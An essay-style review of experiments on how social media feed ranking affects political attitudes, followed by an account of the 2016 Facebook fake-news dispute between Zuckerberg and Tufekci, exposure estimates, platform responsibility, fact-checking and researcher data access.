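In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered one kind of content instead of replacing the whole ranking. Their browser extension intercepted X's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. A post with at least four counted as polarizing. In one experiment the extension moved these posts far down the feed, and in a parallel one it added more of them. The ten-day experiments ran in July and August 2024, and 1,256 people completed them. The extension altered their feeds for the last seven days.

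Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer polarizing posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American partisans. The plausible values for each shift range from almost zero to between four and five degrees. Nearly three quarters of the participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few can have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

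This is good evidence that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their political opponents. It is less clear how far the finding applies to Facebook. The team recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and about a third of what these people saw concerned politics or social issues. Facebook users in 2020 saw far less political content, even allowing for the company's narrower definition of political news, so the same change would have affected fewer posts.

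A later experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to alter the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit together for about six months around the 2024 election. Each of the 9,386 participants received either the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and another added news from credible outlets. With the five alternatives combined, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers' full index of hostility changed by a tiny amount, about 0.03 standard deviations. News knowledge, well-being and support for political violence did not change.

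The experiment also tested how much a company would lose by ranking differently. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day, while time on X rose by about 19 seconds. On desktop computers, where the extension worked, making politics less hostile seems to hurt Facebook's business less than Tufekci's account of the engagement motive would suggest. But because every participant's three feeds changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the fall in hostility was due to the change on Facebook.

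Gauthier and colleagues studied both what happens when people start using a ranked feed and what happens when they stop. About a quarter of their 4,965 participants had been using X's chronological feed, and the rest had been using the ranked one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it.

Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who were moved to the ranked one used X more than those who stayed. Their views on current issues were also more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and their dislike of the other party did not change. Moving people from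 the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

The researchers traced much of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. Those accounts would have kept appearing in a chronological feed, so removing the ranking did not undo its earlier effect. This could explain the null result on Facebook, where Guess's team tested only the removal of ranking, on people who had used a ranked feed for years.

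These findings call for caution because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and only about 1,200 participants had started with one. The conservative direction of the shift may also be particular to X, which Elon Musk had bought the year before. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on Facebook, and it would be hard now because few Facebook users have never had a ranked feed.

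### Exposure and harm

Tufekci's claim in the May column was mainly about what people see. It holds if the same friends and pages produce a very different feed under a different rule, and if Facebook picks the rule. The 2020 experiment established the first point with thousands of randomly assigned users, and nobody disputes the second. The claim doesn't depend on whether those users then changed their minds, just as a newspaper editor who replaces a war report with a celebrity wedding makes an editorial choice even if no reader votes differently.

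A critic who calls the result harmful would also have to show that the feed became worse and that this hurt someone. The 2020 figures make it hard to say which feed was worse, because the chronological feed had less abuse but more unreliable news than Facebook's ranked feed. The answer depends on which problem worries a reader more. Even a worse feed may not have hurt anyone, since people can scroll past a false or angry post without believing it or becoming angrier.

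Feeds may also do harm without changing attitudes. The users who lost reshared posts became less informed, though no more or less polarized, and a citizen who never hears of an important event is worse off whatever their opinions. Ranking may also affect people who never see a given feed, if politicians and publishers learn to write posts that rank highly. Milli and colleagues pointed out that the 2020 experiment could not detect such effects, because it changed the feeds of a few thousand people while politicians and publishers kept writing as before.

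## Election misinformation and Facebook's responsibility

The argument over exposure and harm began in the week after Donald Trump won the election of 8 November 2016, years before most of these experiments. Many commentators blamed the result on fake news and on Facebook for spreading it. "Fake news" then meant invented stories presented as news reports.

Zuckerberg responded on 10 November at Techonomy, a technology conference. According to a transcript that Poynter (2016) published, he said it was "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had influenced the election in any way. Two days later he made his case more carefully in a post, which BGR's *Mark Zuckerberg stands his ground* (2016) reproduced in full.

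Mark Zuckerberg wrote that more than 99% of what people saw on Facebook was authentic. He argued that the few hoaxes were not limited to one party, or even to politics, so they were extremely unlikely to have changed the election's outcome. At an earlier conference, he had said that people vote based on their "lived experiences", and that critics who thought Trump's voters must have been fooled showed a lack of empathy.

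Zuckerberg did not want hoaxes on the site, but he was wary of Facebook becoming an arbiter of truth. He conceded that some hoaxes can be completely debunked, but said that far more stories, including mainstream ones, get the basic idea right and some details wrong, and that many others express opinions that readers would report as false just because they disagree. He had experienced this danger only six months earlier, when conservatives accused Facebook of political bias.

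Tufekci replied on 15 November in "Mark Zuckerberg Is in Denial". In a passage quoted on the progressive news site Common Dreams, she rejected Zuckerberg's claim that both sides had the same problem. She wrote that false anti-Trump stories existed, but that reporters had found false news to be far more common on the right. She also suggested that Facebook could change its algorithm to reinforce users' existing beliefs less and present more factual information.

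In another passage, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Mark Zuckerberg Is in Denial*, Tufekci wrote that only Facebook had the data to establish how much fake news there was, who read it and what influence it had, and that the company decided which researchers could see the data. She compared this to tobacco companies controlling all medical records. She added that Facebook had limited spam once it wanted to, and could do the same with fake news.

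In these passages Tufekci did not claim that fake news caused Trump's victory. Much of the public argument, however, conflated three claims that are not equally well supported. There is strong evidence that fake news spread widely, indirect evidence that Facebook's ranking helped it spread, and weak evidence that it changed the result.

### How widely false stories spread

The day after the column, BuzzFeed News published a comparison of election stories on Facebook from August to election day. The 20 most successful false stories its journalists could find had drawn 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments, compared with 7.4 million for the 20 most successful stories from 19 major news sites. All but three of the false stories openly favoured Trump or attacked Clinton.

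Four of the ten most successful false stories came from Ending the Fed, the site behind the Megyn Kelly hoax that Facebook's Trending list had promoted in August. Its most successful story, which claimed that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump, drew 960,000 engagements, according to LSU's *How Fake News Affected the 2016 Presidential Election*. No election story from the 19 major sites drew as many in those three months.

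A Facebook spokesman objected that the top stories were a tiny fraction of the total. That was a fair criticism of comparing two lists of 20 stories, but later figures for whole sites also look bad for Facebook. In *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu (2018) counted engagement with 570 sites that fact-checkers, journalists or researchers had identified as sources of false stories. At their peak in late 2016, these sites drew roughly 200 million engagements a month on Facebook, while 38 major news sites, including CNN and The New York Times, typically drew 200 to 250 million. Not everything on the 570 sites was false, so the figure overstates engagement with fake stories.

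Engagement counts are also a poor measure of how many people read a story. Someone who likes, comments on and shares a story counts three times, and a commenter who points out that it is false also counts, while someone who only reads it is not counted. BuzzFeed News itself warned that the mainstream stories had probably brought in more traffic. Reading a story changes someone's vote only if they believe it and, as a result, vote differently or stay home.

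Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, tried to estimate exposure to false election stories. They collected 156 such stories, which Facebook users had shared about 38 million times. Assuming 20 page visits per share, which they considered the highest plausible rate, they estimated 760 million visits, or about three for each American adult. Traffic data for 65 fake news sites suggested a lower figure of 0.64 visits per adult in the month around the election.

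The two economists also surveyed 1,208 adults. About 15% remembered seeing a typical fake headline, but about 14% "remembered" headlines that the researchers had invented for the survey. Allcott and Gentzkow treated the difference, 1.2 percentage points before rounding, as genuine memory. The stories they asked about had averaged 386,000 shares each, so scaling up to 38 million shares gives about 1.1 remembered stories per adult. The top of the margin of error gives just under three. These estimates don't count people who saw a false headline in their feed, did not click and later forgot it.

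*Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) used browsing records instead of people's memories and found that Trump supporters were the most likely to visit untrustworthy sites. About 44% of voters saw at least one, according to Scientific American's *“Fake News” Web Sites May Not Have a Major Effect on Elections*. But the sites supplied only about 6% of the news people consumed, Ellwood (2020) reported in *Study sheds light on exposure to fake news*. Moore and Dahlke (2023) found less exposure in browsing during the 2020 election than in 2016, although their list of untrustworthy sites was more than three times as long.

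Fake news in 2016 reached a large minority of Americans but was a small part of what most of them read. Zuckerberg was right that the share was small, but he was wrong to suggest that fake news was evenly split between the two sides. In Allcott and Gentzkow's collection, users shared the pro-Trump stories 30 million times and the pro-Clinton ones 8 million times. The economists acknowledged that fact-checkers might have paid more attention to right-wing claims, but the browsing records also suggest that more fake news favoured Trump.

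Zuckerberg's 99% figure covered everything on Facebook, including family photographs, so it doesn't show how much of the political news was fake. If political news made up 3.9% of what people saw in 2016, as it did in 2020, up to a quarter of it could have been fake without fake stories exceeding 1% of all content. The true proportion was probably much lower, but Zuckerberg had published no data to show what it was. Walter Quattrociocchi, an Italian researcher who studies misinformation, told Poynter (2016) that nobody could support such a sweeping figure, since many posts are "neither verifiable nor falsifiable".

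Tufekci also said in her 2018 Frontline interview that she had seen false news jump "around April, May of 2016", and that Russia's part in it was "kind of a rounding error". The published figures do not clearly show a spring jump. Allcott and colleagues found a steady rise from early 2015, and BuzzFeed News found that the top false stories overtook the top mainstream ones only in the last three months of the campaign.

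Her remark about Russia fits the evidence better, although the most detailed study covers Twitter. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, examined the feeds of 1,496 American users. In the last month of the campaign, an average user's feed contained about four posts a day from Russian influence accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years, but that figure counts anyone who might have seen even one post. These figures don't cover Russia's other main operation, the theft and release of Democratic emails.

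### Whether ranking helped

Facebook was the most important route to these stories. Guess and colleagues found in browsing records that people were more likely to have been on Facebook than on Google, Twitter or webmail just before reaching an untrustworthy site, according to the University of Exeter's *Facebook “prominent gateway” to untrustworthy websites during 2016 US presidential election*. Allcott and Gentzkow similarly found that fake news sites got a much larger share of their visitors from social media than did the leading news sites, which got only about 10% that way.

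But people could have shared the same hoaxes in a chronological feed. In the 2020 experiment, that kind of feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources than the ranked one. Facebook had by then spent four years adding measures against false news, so the result may not hold for 2016, when no outside researcher ran a similar test. Ranking by engagement probably did help the leading hoaxes, because they drew a great many reactions, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

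There is better evidence that Facebook could limit the spread once it tried. Allcott and colleagues found that Facebook engagements with the 570 sites fell by more than half after the election, to about 70 million a month by mid-2018, while shares of their stories on Twitter kept rising. The ratio of Facebook engagements to Twitter shares fell from about 45 to 1 around the election to about 15 to 1 two years later. Ordinary news sites showed no such change.

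The researchers thought that Facebook's new policies were a plausible cause but called the comparison only suggestive. Some of the sites they studied came from fact-checkers who worked with Facebook, so the list was weighted towards sites the company already knew about and may have missed newer ones. Still, the fall supports Tufekci's comparison with spam. It does not prove that ranking had promoted the hoaxes earlier, since a company can suppress a story that its software never promoted.

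### Whether fake news changed the result

Allcott and Gentzkow worked out how persuasive fake news would have had to be to elect Trump, but did not conclude whether it had done so. An earlier study had found that showing voters one more television advertisement moved vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a fake story was as persuasive as an advertisement, three stories per adult would have moved vote shares by about 0.06 points. Clinton needed to win Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania to reverse the result, and she lost Wisconsin by almost 0.8 points. Even if every changed vote had switched from one candidate to the other, and so counted twice in the margin, the effect would have been far too small to change the result.

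A single hoax could be more persuasive than an advertisement. A papal endorsement of Trump, for example, would have been remarkable news if true. But many readers did not believe the hoaxes, and many who saw pro-Trump ones already supported him. The imbalance that undermines Zuckerberg's claim about both sides therefore also weakens the case that fake news swung the election, because the hoaxes reached mostly people who needed little persuading.

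The Russian posts fit this pattern. Eady and colleagues found that strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of them as Democrats or independents did, but found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or votes.

All this makes a decisive effect unlikely but does not justify Zuckerberg's claim that fake news had no influence "in any way". In his own post, he credited Facebook with getting about two million people to vote who might otherwise have stayed at home. Ingram (2016), in *Mark Zuckerberg Continues to Miss the Point on Facebook and Media*, pointed out that the company could not tell advertisers it was hugely influential and also insist that fake news had no effect on users. Those claims are inconsistent, though a reminder to vote and a false story about the Pope may work very differently. Hathaway, in *Why can’t Facebook admit that its fake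 news problem changed the election?*, noted that there were many possibilities between "no effect" and "the only reason", and Zuckerberg had answered only the more extreme critics.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Facebook was causally responsible for the election result if its conduct affected the outcome, morally responsible if it deserves blame for what it did or failed to do, and legally responsible if a court could hold it liable. Tufekci's argument is mainly about moral responsibility. It depends only on a modest causal claim, that Facebook showed false stories to many people and could have shown fewer. Facebook could therefore be at fault even if nobody can prove that those stories changed the result.

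Blame also depends on what the company knew and could have done. Employees had noticed the problem, and one told BuzzFeed News that "fake news ran wild on our platform during the entire campaign season". Tufekci argued in the Frontline interview that if she could see the amount of fake news by eye, Facebook should have seen it in its data. Gizmodo reported that the company had developed a News Feed update that would have identified hoaxes, then shelved it because it affected right-wing sites most. Facebook denied this, so the report is only limited evidence.

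Zuckerberg's worry about judging truth is the most serious objection to Tufekci's case. She acknowledged in the interview that friends at the technology companies used to ask whether she wanted them to be "the minister of truth", and she agreed the question was complicated. Her position also has some tension, since she thinks Facebook has too much power over what people read but was asking it to use that power more actively.

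However, the objection applies mainly to disputed claims and opinions, and much less to invented stories like the Pope's endorsement, which Zuckerberg agreed could be completely debunked. And if no ranking is neutral, as Tufekci had argued in May, Facebook was already making choices about such stories when it based their reach on engagement. By 2018 she also objected to leaving the rules to Zuckerberg ("Who died and made him the king of the public sphere, right?") and wanted society to set some of them.

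Tufekci's argument does not depend on Facebook being legally liable. The First Amendment protects most false political statements, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. Courts disagree about whether Section 230 also protects a platform's own recommendations. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that it does, and one in Richmond reached a similar conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). But an appeals court in Philadelphia held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that recommendations can be the platform's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover.

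The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, it said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. It did not decide whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. This puts companies in an awkward position over the claim that Tufekci attacked. A platform that calls its ranking an editorial judgement strengthens its First Amendment defence but risks losing Section 230 protection, at least under the Philadelphia ruling.

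### Fact-checking and its end in the United States

Within a week of the election, Facebook followed Google in barring fake news sites from its advertising network. On 18 November, Zuckerberg promised more measures. PBS reported that he still did not want Facebook to be the arbiter of truth. He said the company would rely on its users and "trusted third parties".

The third parties were fact-checking organisations, which could mark a story as disputed under a programme that Facebook announced on 15 December 2016. Facebook then warned users before they shared it and showed potentially false stories to fewer people. This was close to what Tufekci had asked for, and it let Facebook reduce a story's reach without deciding whether it was true.

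Allcott and colleagues cited one study in which Facebook's "disputed" label slightly reduced belief in false headlines, and another in which some people took the lack of a label as a sign that a story was true. Facebook dropped the label within about a year but kept the fact-checkers.

In September 2017, after Facebook disclosed that Russian accounts had bought political advertisements, Zuckerberg wrote in a post about his Techonomy remark, "Calling that crazy was dismissive and I regret it." But he maintained that Facebook had affected the election far more by giving people a voice and helping them to vote.

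On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, a system copied from X, in which users write corrections and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Meta has said that a note, unlike a fact-checker's rating, does not reduce a post's distribution. By Tufekci's argument, this loss of reduced distribution is the larger change, because Facebook's ranking may now keep promoting a false story even when a correction appears beside it.

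### Researchers' access to data

Tufekci complained that only Facebook could measure the influence of fake news, and for the 2016 election that is still largely true. Studies of Facebook's part in the election relied on public engagement counts, surveys and browsing records, none of which show what appeared in people's Facebook feeds.

Outsiders have since lost CrowdTangle, which was useful for tracking how stories spread on social media. Facebook acquired it in the week of the election, and Hathaway worried at the time that the company was taking control of a tool its critics needed. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, contains public posts and view counts but is open only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms.

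Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by national regulators have been able to use the EU's Digital Services Act to request unpublished data from large platforms, including data about how their recommendation systems work. The platforms can object to a request, but a regulator decides. A few days before this access began, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was making it too hard for researchers to obtain even public data.

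The right covers research into risks within the European Union, so it would not ordinarily help someone studying an American election. No federal law gives researchers in the United States an equivalent right. They can apply to Meta or bypass it with browser extensions, which several recent feed experiments used. Extensions only record what consenting volunteers see after installing them, so they cannot recover what Americans saw in the autumn of 2016.
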